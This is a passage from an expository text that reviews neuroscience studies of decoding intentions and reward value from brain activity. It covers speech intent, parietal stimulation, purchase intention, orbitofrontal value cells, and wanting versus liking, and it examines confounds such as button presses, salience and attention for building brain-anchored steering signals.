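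In three participants, Kunz and colleagues could decode the word from the lower part of the motor cortex in all these conditions. For one participant, accuracy was 97.9% when she attempted to speak and 72.6% when she imagined the movements of speaking. For another, it was 80.0% for attempted speech and 92.1% for listening. Guessing would give 14.3%. Activity patterns for the same word were similar across conditions, although usually weaker when participants did not attempt to speak. So a decoder can identify a word from motor cortex activity even when the person does not intend to say it.

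This first experiment could not show whether the brain also marked the intention to speak. Participants had attempted and imagined the words in separate blocks, and the average firing of neurons near an electrode drifts over time. To remove the drift, the researchers subtracted each block's average activity, but this also removed any signal shared by all attempts to speak.

Kunz and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that mixed attempted and imagined words at random within each block. Let $c_{\text{att}}$ be the average activity across all attempted words and $c_{\text{im}}$ the average across all imagined words. The researchers defined the "motor-intent" dimension as the direction from one to the other:

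$$v = \frac{c_{\text{att}} - c_{\text{im}}}{\lVert c_{\text{att}} - c_{\text{im}} \rVert}$$

In three participants, attempting a word instead of imagining it changed the activity about as much as switching to a different word did. In the fourth, it changed the activity more.

To find out what this direction carried, Kunz and colleagues removed it from every recording $x$:

$$x_{\text{res}} = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

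They then trained a decoder to distinguish all 14 combinations of word and condition. Without the motor-intent dimension, the decoder identified the words about as well as before but was significantly worse at telling attempted from imagined speech. It could still partly distinguish the two, perhaps because attempted words produced stronger patterns. This is close to the separation that critics of brain-anchored steering demand, with the content largely in one part of the signal and the attitude in another.

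One participant, who had ALS and depended on a ventilator, could move only his eyes. His attempts to speak produced no visible movement or sound, but the dimension still separated them from imagined speech. His data are especially useful because the other three participants' attempts could produce movements, sounds or both, and the brain's response to these might have contributed to the difference.

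Effort is harder to rule out. Participants found attempted speech more tiring, so the dimension might partly reflect effort in general. The researchers could test this by asking people to imagine a word while they attempt to clench a fist. If the signal along this dimension looks the same as in attempted speech, it isn't specific to an intention to speak.

The seven words also give only limited evidence on the changed-words test. A stricter version would estimate $v$ from six of the words and check whether it separates attempted from imagined speech for the seventh. Kunz and colleagues did show that a decoder can use this difference in whole sentences. They trained it to output text for attempted sentences and silence for imagined ones. In tests on stored recordings, it largely ignored imagined sentences without getting worse at decoding attempted ones.

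A real choice test would let participants decide for themselves whether to attempt or imagine each word. Here the instructions told them which to do, so the signal could predict little that the decoder's user couldn't already predict from the instructions.

Even if the dimension passed all these tests, it would represent a very narrow intention. It distinguishes trying to speak now from imagining speech, but it doesn't show why the person wants to speak or what they hope to achieve. A witness who tells the truth and one who lies are both trying to speak, so their motor-intent signals could be the same.

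Kunz and colleagues also found direct evidence that silent speech can be mistaken for an intention to move. One participant memorized a sequence of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. During the delay before she moved, the researchers could decode all three directions from an area of motor cortex involved in speech. They could not decode the directions when she had to remember only one arrow, or when the sequence appeared as a drawing made of lines, even though she still had to plan hand movements.

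She had probably named the arrows silently. Decoding was better when the researchers told her to remember the arrows verbally than when they told her to remember them visually. Decoders trained on her attempts to say words such as "up" and "right" also worked above chance when she used the verbal strategy. A second participant showed a weaker effect, and only after the signal to move.

The same thing could have happened in the experiment by Haynes and colleagues if participants silently repeated the task names. The researchers decoded from different areas, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but comparing verbal and visual strategies would be a good control for a repeat of their study.

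### Producing an intention with electricity

*Movement intention after parietal cortex stimulation in humans* (Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues, 2009) describes what amounts to an intervention test on seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. When surgeons stimulated the right inferior parietal cortex, near the back of the brain, patients reported a strong wish to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the same area on the left made them want to move their lips or talk.

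Stimulating the parietal cortex with a stronger current made patients believe they had moved, although electrodes on their muscles detected no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, which is further forward, made patients move their mouths or limbs, but they denied having moved. Parietal activity therefore seems to contribute to the feeling of intending to move, and this feeling and movement can each occur without the other.

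This is stronger evidence of causation than a decoding study could provide. But it only partly passes the intervention test, because the stimulation changed what the patients reported feeling without making them act on it. The urge also served no purpose of theirs. Someone who suddenly feels a wish to lick her lips has not committed to a plan, so the finding is better evidence about the urge to move than about intentions in Bratman's sense.

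### Other people's intentions

Some studies with "intention" in the title measure how people recognize the intentions of others. Koul, Cavallo and colleagues (2018), in *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features*, showed people videos of a hand reaching for a bottle. The person in the video meant either to drink or to pour, and each video ended as the fingers touched the bottle. The researchers analysed data from 20 viewers and decoded the intention in the video from activity in the viewers' inferior parietal cortex with an accuracy of 0.78.

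The accuracy in an early visual area was also 0.78. This makes sense because the two intentions produced slightly different hand movements, and the researchers had picked videos in which those differences were informative. The study shows that the brain responds to subtle clues about someone else's plans. But the viewers did not intend to drink or pour anything themselves. Their task in every video was to work out what the other person was going to do.

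Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues (2013) studied a similar ability in *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions*, using stories about people who caused harm deliberately or by accident. Activity patterns in the right temporoparietal junction, an area involved in thinking about other minds, differed between deliberate and accidental harm. People whose patterns differed more also made a sharper moral distinction between the two kinds of harm.

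A vector built on this signal might help a model represent whether someone caused harm on purpose, which is closer to human values than the meaning of a single word. However, the vector would encode the intention that the reader attributes to a character, and some of what matters for blame, not the reader's own intentions.

### Check whether a purchase intention is a button press

*Neural Correlates of Garment Fit and Purchase Intention* (Kim, Kwon and Kim, 2021) is a study of online shopping and a good exercise in finding simpler explanations. In it, 39 women looked at clothes on a mannequin or on a model with the participant's own face. They first pressed a button to rate how well each garment would fit, from 0 to 3. They then saw the price and rated how much they wanted to buy the garment. The researchers counted any purchase rating above 0 as an intention to buy, and tried to predict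 that intention from brain activity during the fit rating.

The best result, 83.1%, came from an area that Kim and colleagues identify as the right superior parietal lobule. They suggest that this area helped participants imagine wearing the clothes. But the reported coordinates are close to the brain area that controls and senses the hand, and the second-best result, 80.3%, came from almost the same position in the other hemisphere. Participants were pressing a button with a finger at the time, so the first check should be whether the buttons alone could predict the purchase ratings.

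The averages in the paper suggest that they could. Participants gave a fit rating of 0 on 35% of trials. On those trials the average purchase rating was only 0.10, which means that at most about 10% of them can have counted as an intention to buy. Overall, 48% of trials showed no intention to buy. Now consider a rule that ignores the brain and predicts an intention to buy whenever the fit rating is above 0. It is correct in two cases:

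$$\text{fit rating 0, no intention to buy} \geq 0.35 \times 0.90 = 0.315$$
$$\text{fit rating above 0, intention to buy} \geq 0.65 - (0.48 - 0.315) = 0.485$$

The rule is therefore right on at least about 80% of trials. The reported 83.1% is the area under a curve that compares hits with false alarms, not the percentage of trials decoded correctly. By that measure, the rule would score at least about 79%. These estimates are approximate because they combine averages across participants, but they show that a decoder could do nearly as well as the reported result just by detecting which button a person had pressed.

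The overall activity levels also fit this explanation. Near the hand area, activity was higher on the left side of the brain when participants later wanted to buy, and higher on the right side when they didn't. Each side of the brain mainly controls the opposite hand, so we would expect this pattern if participants gave low ratings with the left hand and high ratings with the right. Kim and colleagues do not report which hand or finger went with each rating, so this remains a suspicion. They interpret the difference as a shift between internal and external processing.

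A new study could remove the problem by copying Haynes and colleagues. Participants would decide before seeing which button meant which answer, and the positions of the answers would change at random. The researchers should also check whether a decoder trained on intentions can tell the buttons apart on trials where a cue indicates which one to press. If it can, it is probably detecting movement. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) used a similar comparison. Participants waiting for a target could choose when to skip ahead, and in another block they skipped only when instructed. The researchers matched the frequency and timing of skips in the two blocks, so the main difference was whether participants had chosen the timing themselves.

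Even without the button presses, the decoder could be recognizing the garment instead of the wish to buy it. Kim and colleagues showed the same 42 garments in both halves of the shopping experiment and compared activity patterns across the halves. A participant who liked a particular sweater would probably like it both times, so recognizing the sweater could be enough to predict the choice. This is worth checking because visual areas also predicted purchases. Holding out whole garments from training would help, just as holding out whole passages does in studies of reading. For a proper fixed-words test, the researchers would have to show the same picture and change whether the person planned to buy the garment, for example by telling her that she already owned one.

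Participants were also nearly 0.2 seconds slower to rate the fit of garments they later wanted to buy. Kim and colleagues accounted for this by including the duration of each response in their model of brain activity, but that doesn't remove other effects of hesitation or greater interest. It would be safer to match the response times of the two groups of trials for each participant and run the decoder again.

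People seldom want clothes that don't fit, so part of any purchase signal may also be a judgement about fit. If $r$ is the fit rating, $s$ the garment and its price, $b$ the brain signal and $c$ the later purchase, the researchers should check whether $P(c \mid s, r, b)$ predicts new purchases better than $P(c \mid s, r)$. Here $c$ should be an actual purchase. Kim and colleagues told participants that they could buy one garment at the end of the session, but they tried to predict answers to the question "How much do you want to buy?"

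Someone can want a sweater without intending to buy it. To look for the commitment that Bratman describes, researchers could let participants decide to buy a sweater and then put a small obstacle in the way, such as a sold-out size or a longer delivery time. Participants who intend to buy the sweater should look for another way to get it, while those who merely like it may move on to the next one. A signal that predicts this persistence among people who like the sweater equally would be much better evidence of an intention than one that predicts a rating.

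## Decode reward and value and rule out attention

Researchers have had more success with value than with intentions. They can estimate how much someone values an option from what the person chooses, bids or gives up for it, and look for brain activity that rises and falls with that value. But attention, excitement and speed of response often rise and fall with value too.

### Four quantities to keep apart

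Suppose a diner is choosing between soup, which is worth 4 to her on some scale, and cake, which is worth 6. These are the offer values, and they stay the same whichever dish she picks. If she picks the cake, the chosen value is 6. The cake turns out to be better than she expected and gives her 9, which is the experienced reward. The reward prediction error is the difference between the reward $r$ and the value $V$ that she expected:

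$$\delta = r - V = 9 - 6 = 3$$

If the cake had been stale and worth only 2 to her, the error would have been −4. In reinforcement learning, a mathematical account of learning from reward, the error updates the expectation:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\delta$$

With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.5, she would expect 7.5 from the cake next time. When rewards arrive over several steps, the error also includes the change in what the person expects to get later:

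$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the total reward expected from situation $s$ onwards, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

Mixing these up would produce the wrong vector, because one built from prediction errors would encode "better than expected" instead of "good". If the diner had expected 9 from the cake and got 9, she would have enjoyed it just as much, but the prediction error would have been zero. A patient who expected agony at the dentist and felt only moderate pain has a positive prediction error from an unpleasant event.

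Offer values can also combine in several ways. In the example, the cake's value exceeds the soup's by 2, and the two values average 5. *The influence of contextual reward statistics on risk preference* describes a continuing debate over whether the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) reflects the difference or the average during a choice. The two are hard to separate because they are highly correlated in many experiments. For instance, if the cake's value rises from 6 to 8, both go up.

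### Trade one juice for another

The most detailed recordings of value come from monkeys choosing between juices. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recording neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, the area above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. A monkey that prefers juice A will take juice B if offered enough of it. If the monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of A or three drops of B, a drop of A is worth three drops of B to that monkey.

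A later study from Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory, by Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, estimates this exchange rate by fitting a curve to all the choices. Leaving out the terms for stimulation and for the order of the offers, the curve is

$$P(\text{choose } B) = \Phi\!\left(a_0 + a_1 \log\frac{q_B}{q_A}\right), \qquad \rho = e^{-a_0/a_1}$$

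where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the amounts on offer and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The monkey is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens when $q_B/q_A$ equals $\rho$. The slope $a_1$ measures how consistent the choices are.

The laboratory's university, Washington University in St. Louis, describes three groups of neurons from these experiments. Suppose again that one drop of A is worth three of B. An "offer value" cell for juice B responds according to the value of the B on offer, even if the monkey then takes A. A "chosen value" cell responds according to the value of whichever juice the monkey chooses, so its response is the same for one drop of A as for three drops of B. A "chosen juice" cell responds according to which juice the monkey picks, regardless of the amount. The responses did not depend on whether A appeared on the left or the right,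 which makes it unlikely that the neurons were encoding a movement.

In a second study, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad changed the alternatives (*The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, 2007). Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains the result with a restaurant menu, where some neurons would respond to steak in the same way whether the other dish was salmon or lobster. If each dish has a value that doesn't depend on the rest of the menu, preferences will be consistent, so someone who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon will also prefer lobster to salmon.

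The chosen value cells pass a version of the changed-words test, because their response follows the value when the juice changes. Ballesta and colleagues also cite evidence that variation in each group's activity correlates with variation in the monkeys' choices. This evidence meets the choice test as long as the offers themselves don't explain the variation.

For the fixed-words test, an experimenter can keep the food the same and reduce the appetite for it. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex whose response to an odour associated with a juice weakens once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. People show the same effect in fMRI. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* reports that the response to tomato juice fell to zero after people drank as much of it as they wanted, while the response to chocolate milk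 did not. The taste of tomato juice had not changed, so this signal depends on what the juice is worth to the person at that moment. A general loss of alertness doesn't explain the drop, since it should have weakened the response to chocolate milk as well.

### Use gains and losses to separate value from salience

Salience is how strongly something stands out or arouses a person, whether it is good or bad. Researchers can easily mistake it for value in experiments that offer only rewards, because a large prize is both more valuable and more exciting than a small one. Including losses separates the two, because losing $10 is worse than losing $1 but more likely to grab someone's attention.

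The table gives invented responses for three voxels in an experiment that crosses gains and losses with large and small amounts.

| Outcome | Voxel that tracks value | Voxel that tracks salience | Voxel that responds only to large gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose $10 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Lose $1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Win $1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Win $10 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Anyone who looked only at the gains would see the same thing in all three voxels, namely a response that is one unit higher for $10 than for $1. To tell them apart, write $G$ for gains, $L$ for losses, and the subscripts for large and small. Then calculate two contrasts:

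$$\text{value} = (G_{\text{large}} - G_{\text{small}}) + (L_{\text{small}} - L_{\text{large}})$$
$$\text{salience} = (G_{\text{large}} - G_{\text{small}}) + (L_{\text{large}} - L_{\text{small}})$$

The value voxel scores 2 on the value contrast and 0 on the salience contrast, and the salience voxel scores 0 and 2. The third voxel scores 1 on both, so a positive value contrast isn't enough to identify a value voxel. The builder should also check that activity falls as losses grow.

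*Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation* applied the same idea to people's own ratings. Participants rated how pleasant each cue was, with 5 as neutral. The rating measured value, and its squared distance from 5 measured salience. Cues rated 8 and 2 differ in value but have the same salience, $3^2 = 9$. With both measures in the regression, activity still rose with value in the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides of the brain and in the left posterior parietal cortex.

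This control assumes that people pay as much attention to a good thing as to an equally bad one, which may be false. A hungry person may stare at cake and barely glance at stale bread. Wins and losses also depend on expectations, since winning $1 can feel like a loss to someone who hoped for $10.

Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that because researchers infer value from choices, anything that influences choices will correlate with value, citing Maunsell (2004). They list attention, arousal, surprise, learning and the vigour of the response among the alternative explanations, and note that nobody can fully control covert attention, which shifts without eye movements. Attention can also change preferences, so people sometimes like an item more because they attended to it.

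Response speed is another confound. Ballesta's monkeys responded faster when the chosen juice was worth more, so a decoder that appears to detect value could instead be detecting how fast an animal is about to respond. Experimenters can limit these problems by recording where people look, matching response times, and adding a second task, such as spotting a small dot, that demands the same attention to every item. If value can still be decoded with these controls in place, attention is a much less plausible explanation.

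### Where fMRI finds value

The largest systematic check on the human evidence is a meta-analysis by Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), *The valuation system*. It combined 206 fMRI studies, which had a total of 3,857 participants. The outcomes included money, drinks, pictures and social feedback, but not physical pain or drugs. For each voxel, Bartra and colleagues calculated the percentage of studies that reported an effect within 10 millimetres. This percentage measures how consistently studies find an effect in the same place, but not how large the effect is.

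The vmPFC and the striatum, a deep structure that includes the nucleus accumbens, stood out. Among studies that found more activity for better outcomes, 56% reported it in the vmPFC and 72.5% in the striatum. Among studies that found more activity for worse outcomes, the figures were 15.6% and 28.6%. The posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the brain's inner surface, also responded mostly to better outcomes.

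In the anterior insula, a fold of cortex behind the temples, activity instead rose with both larger rewards and larger penalties, like the salience voxel in the table. Parts of the striatum, especially towards the back and top, showed the same pattern. In one common task, a cue announces a possible gain or loss and the participant must then respond quickly. Eleven studies reported where activity was higher while people anticipated worse outcomes in such tasks, and nine of them found it at the same spot in the right striatum. A builder who labelled activity there as reward could end up with a vector for preparing for a loss.

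The vmPFC looks better, but there is little evidence on losses. Only ten studies reported any area where activity was higher for smaller penalties than for larger ones. Bartra and colleagues therefore can't rule out that the vmPFC responds to rewards and is flat for penalties, like the third voxel in the table.

In the meta-analysis, 81.5% of the studies that measured value while people were considering their options found an effect in the vmPFC, compared with 51.4% of those that measured it when the outcome arrived. The striatum showed no clear difference between the stages. Only two clusters met all five criteria: more positive than negative effects, effects during decisions, effects at outcomes, effects for money, and effects for direct rewards such as juice. One was in the front part of the ventral striatum (4.0 cubic centimetres) and the other in the vmPFC (3.6 cubic centimetres).

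Even activity in a brain region linked to reward doesn't prove that someone is experiencing a reward. Bartra and colleagues cite an analysis by Ariely and Berns of 1,351 brain imaging studies, 68 of which involved reward. Activity in the nucleus accumbens multiplied by nine the odds that a study involved reward. But only 5% of the studies involved reward, so the resulting probability was about 32%.

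*A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity* (Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack, 2017) combined 466 experiments and found that value areas overlap considerably with the default mode network, which is typically more active when people are not concentrating on an external task. The overlap includes the central vmPFC. If choices between attractive options are also easier, people may concentrate less on them, which could raise vmPFC activity for reasons that have little to do with value. Experimenters should therefore vary the difficulty of a choice separately from the value of the options.

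### Does the signal generalise across kinds of reward?

When money and juice both activate the vmPFC, the brain might be using a common code for value, or it might be using different, neighbouring neurons for each. A meta-analysis of activation locations can't distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers can get closer to an answer by training a decoder on one kind of reward and testing it on another, or by comparing the activity patterns the two evoke.

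*Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals* (Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues, 2014) compared patterns of brain activity while people saw complex scenes and tasted basic flavours. The patterns represented pleasantness on a continuous scale, distinct from the physical properties of the stimuli and the kinds of objects in the scenes. This code was specific to sights in areas of the lower temporal lobe and to tastes in the anterior insula, but was the same for both in the orbitofrontal cortex. The orbitofrontal cortex was also the only area where data from other people could be used to classify how pleasant an experience was for one person.

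This is good evidence on the changed-words test, since a picture and a taste have almost nothing in common as stimuli. It also suggests that a value vector need not be built from scratch for each individual. But the study measured how pleasant an experience was, and people sometimes choose things they don't enjoy, so the code is closer to experienced reward than to the offer values that guide a choice.

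*Representations of modality specific affective processing* found the opposite with pictures and sounds. Brain activity distinguished positive from negative within each sense, but not across the two. This study looked at the whole brain and gave participants a task that did not concern the emotional quality of the stimuli. Either difference could explain the conflict. A general code may appear mainly when people are evaluating what they perceive, in which case passive recordings would be a poor source for it.

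Studies of economic value usually measure willingness to pay instead of pleasantness. According to *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Chib and colleagues found one region of the vmPFC whose activity tracked what people would pay for snacks, trinkets and gambles for money. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* found that activity in the ventral striatum, vmPFC and posterior parietal cortex correlated with preference rankings across four categories of goods. The correlation remained when the researchers left out the preferences for any one category.

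A stricter check uses trade-offs. The review *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* is critical of the idea of a common currency, but it describes a study in which the back part of the vmPFC and orbitofrontal cortex tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for views of attractive faces. There is no obvious reason why two unrelated codes in the same place would track that rate.

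The brain also encodes particular kinds of value. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* summarizes imaging research as finding a common value signal in the vmPFC and nearby orbitofrontal cortex, with signals for separate attributes spread through the rest of the brain. For example, a salad's healthiness and tastiness could have separate signals that later combine into one overall value.

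A recent smell study, *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors*, points out that a decoder trained on all odours may only tell pleasant ones from unpleasant ones, without measuring how pleasant or unpleasant they are. The researchers therefore trained and tested separate decoders within the pleasant odours and within the unpleasant ones. They could predict pleasantness in both groups from the amygdala, the piriform cortex (which processes smell), the orbitofrontal cortex and the vmPFC. Predictions from the amygdala and piriform cortex were more accurate for unpleasant odours, so a decoder built from those two areas would measure disgust better than enjoyment.

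A brain area that carries a general value code can also carry information about the stimulus. *A Neural Mechanism in the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex for Preferring High-Fat Foods* decoded people's bids for foods from the orbitofrontal cortex while the food was in their mouths. It also decoded the food's sliding friction, a physical property that contributes to the feel of fat. Friction affected the bids, but the researchers could still decode it after removing the part that correlated with the bids. Anyone building a value vector from this area should instead remove friction before decoding the bids, because the vector may otherwise partly encode creaminess.

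The current task also affects value signals. When Castegnetti's participants imagined themselves on a desert island, their vmPFC activity tracked an item's usefulness only for the current goal. *Task state representations in vmPFC mediate relevant and irrelevant value signals* (Moneta, Garvert and colleagues, 2023) reports value signals in the same region for both relevant and irrelevant information. *Can we have a second helping?*, a preregistered replication, found that vmPFC activity tracked people's food choices more closely while they were choosing than while they were rating taste. *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations* found that vmPFC patterns predicted an option's overall value, and that giving people a different goal did not change the accuracy. These results are compatible if the vmPFC combines whatever currently matters into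 one overall value. A decoder could then be equally accurate under two goals, even if the same salad were worth more under one of them.

### The case against values in the brain

Hayden and Niv question whether there is any such value to decode. They define value as a single number for an item's worth, which is on the same scale for every kind of good and doesn't depend on the alternatives. They accept that the brain may be able to calculate such numbers when it has to, but doubt that it normally chooses this way.

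Traditionally, the argument for a common scale is that consistent choices mathematically require one, so, as *Representations of Value in the Brain* notes, it was natural to expect one in the nervous system. Hayden and Niv answer with Milton Friedman's comparison to a billiards player, who makes shots as if he understood geometry without needing to. People could likewise choose as if they were comparing values without doing so. Their choices are also often inconsistent. Some people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single set of values can produce.

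People can also choose without calculating each option's total value. Someone looking for a flat can compare prices first and look at the neighbourhood only if the prices are close. In laboratory studies, people who could decide what information to see tended to compare options one attribute at a time instead of evaluating each option in turn. Such rules can produce internal quantities that correlate with value but are not value. Hayden and Niv compare this to honeybees choosing a nest site. Each scout checks three or four of about twenty relevant features, estimates them badly, and recruits other bees if the site seems good enough. The strength of a scout's recruiting signal correlates weakly with the site's overall quality, although no bee has calculated that quality.

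Hayden and Niv's neural argument starts with an experiment by Tremblay and Schultz (1999). Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to reward B when the alternative was the better reward A, and strongly when it was the worse reward C. This response shows that the monkey prefers B to C, but not how much B is worth. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found more stable responses, but say most studies find that the response depends on the alternatives.

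They also point out that some neurons fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relation to value. If an experiment uses only three or four options, a set of neurons whose activity identifies each option will include some that happen to fire most for the best one. A decoder trained on these neurons would appear to read value when it was only identifying the options.

Hayden and Niv suggest a test that could rule out a code for the identity of the pictures. If the response encodes value, then when a picture that promises 0.1 ml of juice appears twice, the combined response should match the response to a different picture that promises 0.2 ml. There is no reason to expect an identity code to add up this way. In 2021 they knew of no one who had run this test.

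Hayden and Niv propose that the brain learns policies, which are tendencies to choose one action over another, rather than values. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A well-known algorithm called the actor-critic model can end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always chooses the third action, which brings as much juice as any strategy could. But the weights score the first and fourth actions equally, although the fourth brings three times as much juice. Brain activity that encoded these weights would easily pass the choice test but would be a poor guide to what the animal values.

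People sometimes behave as this account predicts. Palminteri and colleagues had participants learn which of two options brought more rewards, and separately which of two options brought fewer penalties. Participants then chose between the worse rewarding option and the better penalizing one. They tended to choose the one that sometimes penalized them, apparently because it had been the better of its pair, whereas someone who had learned the options' values would have chosen the other.

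Hayden and Niv's broadest argument concerns measurement. Researchers can estimate value only from preferences, so they could distinguish a neuron that followed value perfectly from one that followed preference only if value and preference differed. But if they did differ, it isn't clear how anyone would measure the value. This is a serious problem for economics, but less of one for steering, because a builder could use a reliable signal of preference as long as it carried over to new options. Under the policy account, it might not, because a tendency learned among one set of options may be meaningless among others.

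### Change the signal and see whether choices follow

Padoa-Schioppa also saw that finding value signals in neurons did not prove that those signals guide choice. He told Medical Xpress (2020) that they can also guide learning, emotion, attention and aspects of movement. So Ballesta and colleagues stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex in three monkeys while the animals chose between juices.

In the first experiment, the two offers appeared one after the other. A strong current of at least 100 microamperes during the first offer made the monkeys more likely to choose the second, and the same current during the second offer made them more likely to choose the first. The stimulation seems to have disrupted the monkeys' evaluation of whichever juice was on screen. Stimulation during the second offer, when the monkeys could first compare the two, also made their choices less consistent.

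Disrupting a brain area can impair choice for many reasons, so the second experiment is more informative. Neurons for the two juices are intermixed, which means that an electrode can't activate only those for juice A. Ballesta and colleagues got around this by exploiting the way the cells adapt. An offer value cell spreads its firing over the range of values on offer, roughly as

$$f = f_0 + g\,\frac{V}{\Delta V}$$

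where $f$ is the firing rate, $f_0$ the rate when the juice is worth nothing, $g$ a constant, and $\Delta V$ the range of values. If a weak current raises firing by $\Delta f$, the effect is the same as raising the value by $\Delta V\,\Delta f/g$. So if juice A varies between 0 and 3 units of value and juice B between 0 and 9, a current that adds a tenth of the range adds 0.3 to A and 0.9 to B. The monkey should then choose B more often.

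Across 97 sessions at 50 microamperes, the shift in choices correlated strongly with the difference between the two ranges in both monkeys. In some cases the researchers ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and electrode position, changing only which juice had the wider range. A general increase in attention or excitement would not predict which juice benefits. The monkeys also chose faster under stimulation, as they normally did when the juice was worth more.

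This is the best intervention test of a specific prediction about choice in the literature on value, and it is difficult to reconcile with the idea that these cells only recognize pictures. It doesn't fully answer Hayden and Niv, though, because it relied on cells whose firing depends on the range of recent offers, which is a relative code. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* addresses this by arguing that the rest of the decision circuit must correct for the adaptation, since changing the range did not change the monkeys' preferences. A decoder would need the same correction. Without it, a cell's response to a given amount of juice could mean different things on different days. The options were also all juices, so the experiment provides no evidence about a scale that covers every kind of good.

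A follow-up, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak stimulation can also disrupt the comparison between offers without altering their values. However, switching the area off has given mixed results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found that inactivating the inner part of the region had no effect in rats, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes the results of lesions and inactivation in general as conflicting. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, stress that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have already experienced. They consider it at least as likely that the area predicts what will happen as that it signals value.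 The area could still influence choices when it is working, even if other areas can take over after it is switched off.

In humans, the evidence from interventions is weaker. Cecchi, Collomb-Clerc and colleagues (2024) disrupted economic choices by stimulating the brain through implanted electrodes (*Direct stimulation of anterior insula and vmPFC disrupts economic choices*). *Selective alteration of human value decisions with medial frontal tDCS* applied a weak current through the scalp and found changes in choices that closely matched the predictions of a computer model of the circuit. *Economic and social values in the brain* links damage to the vmPFC with indecisiveness and poor economic decisions. The vmPFC therefore likely contributes to human choice. But disrupting choices is only part of the intervention test, which also requires that raising the signal for one option makes people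 choose that option more. The scalp stimulation comes closest to meeting this requirement, but its current spreads too widely to isolate the signal for a single option.

### What a human recording can resolve

Human recordings are much coarser than those from monkeys. Each fMRI voxel typically averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. In the orbitofrontal cortex, a voxel is likely to contain separate cells for the value of each offer, the value of the chosen item and the identity of that item. Bartra and colleagues mention evidence that roughly equal numbers of neurons increase and decrease their firing as value rises. If two groups of the same size change by the same amount in opposite directions, their average stays the same. fMRI can therefore miss a strong value code, and any signal it detects may be a small imbalance between the groups.

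In people, fMRI can show that activity in an area rises with value across many trials, but it gives a poor reading of any single trial. Castegnetti's decoders, for example, were about 52% accurate in the vmPFC. The slow blood response also blurs the offer, the choice and the outcome together when they follow one another quickly. To separate offer value from prediction error, experimenters need to put delays of varying length between these events.

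The choice test is hard for human value signals to pass because the builder already has the ratings and bids. The brain signal is worth recording only if adding it to them improves predictions of new choices. Many studies show that brain activity correlates with ratings or bids, but these correlations don't establish that it improves those predictions.

The participants' valuations also need to be honest, or the comparison will make the brain signal look better than it is. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, limited their meta-analysis to studies that used a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction, partly because mixing different tasks can distort which brain areas seem to matter. In this auction, the participant names the most she would pay for an item, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the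 item at that price. She could miss an item she wants by bidding too low or overpay by bidding too high, so her best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to her.

A builder could combine this auction with the satiety experiment. Hungry participants would bid for a range of foods and bid to avoid eating some unpleasant ones, so that the decoder could not rely on salience. They would then eat one food until they wanted no more of it and bid again while looking at the same photographs. A decoder trained on the other foods before the meal should predict the lower bids for the food they ate. It should also predict which food people take when their bids for two foods are equal, since that choice can't be predicted from the bids.

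Even a decoder that did all this would mainly measure how much something is worth to the person at that moment, which may not be what she endorses. A general value code also gives the strength of a desire but not its object, so the builder would still have to get the object from another source, such as the text and pictures the person was shown.

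## Separate endorsed values from what is rewarding now

For a smoker who wishes she didn't smoke, a more accurate value decoder would only reproduce her craving more precisely. Research on addiction explains how the brain can produce a strong motivational signal for something a person doesn't endorse or even enjoy.

### Wanting without liking

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, distinguish "wanting" from liking. Liking is the pleasure of consuming a reward, while "wanting" is the pull the reward exerts, especially when a person encounters a cue for it. According to *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, the quotation marks distinguish this pull from ordinary wanting, a desire for a goal that the person can state.

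The first evidence came from rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the chemical messenger dopamine in the striatum. They never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, but they still showed normal signs of liking, such as licking their lips, when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without liking it more. In people, suppressing dopamine reduces how much they want a reward but not how much they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, rate milkshakes normally even when they are too apathetic to seek them out.

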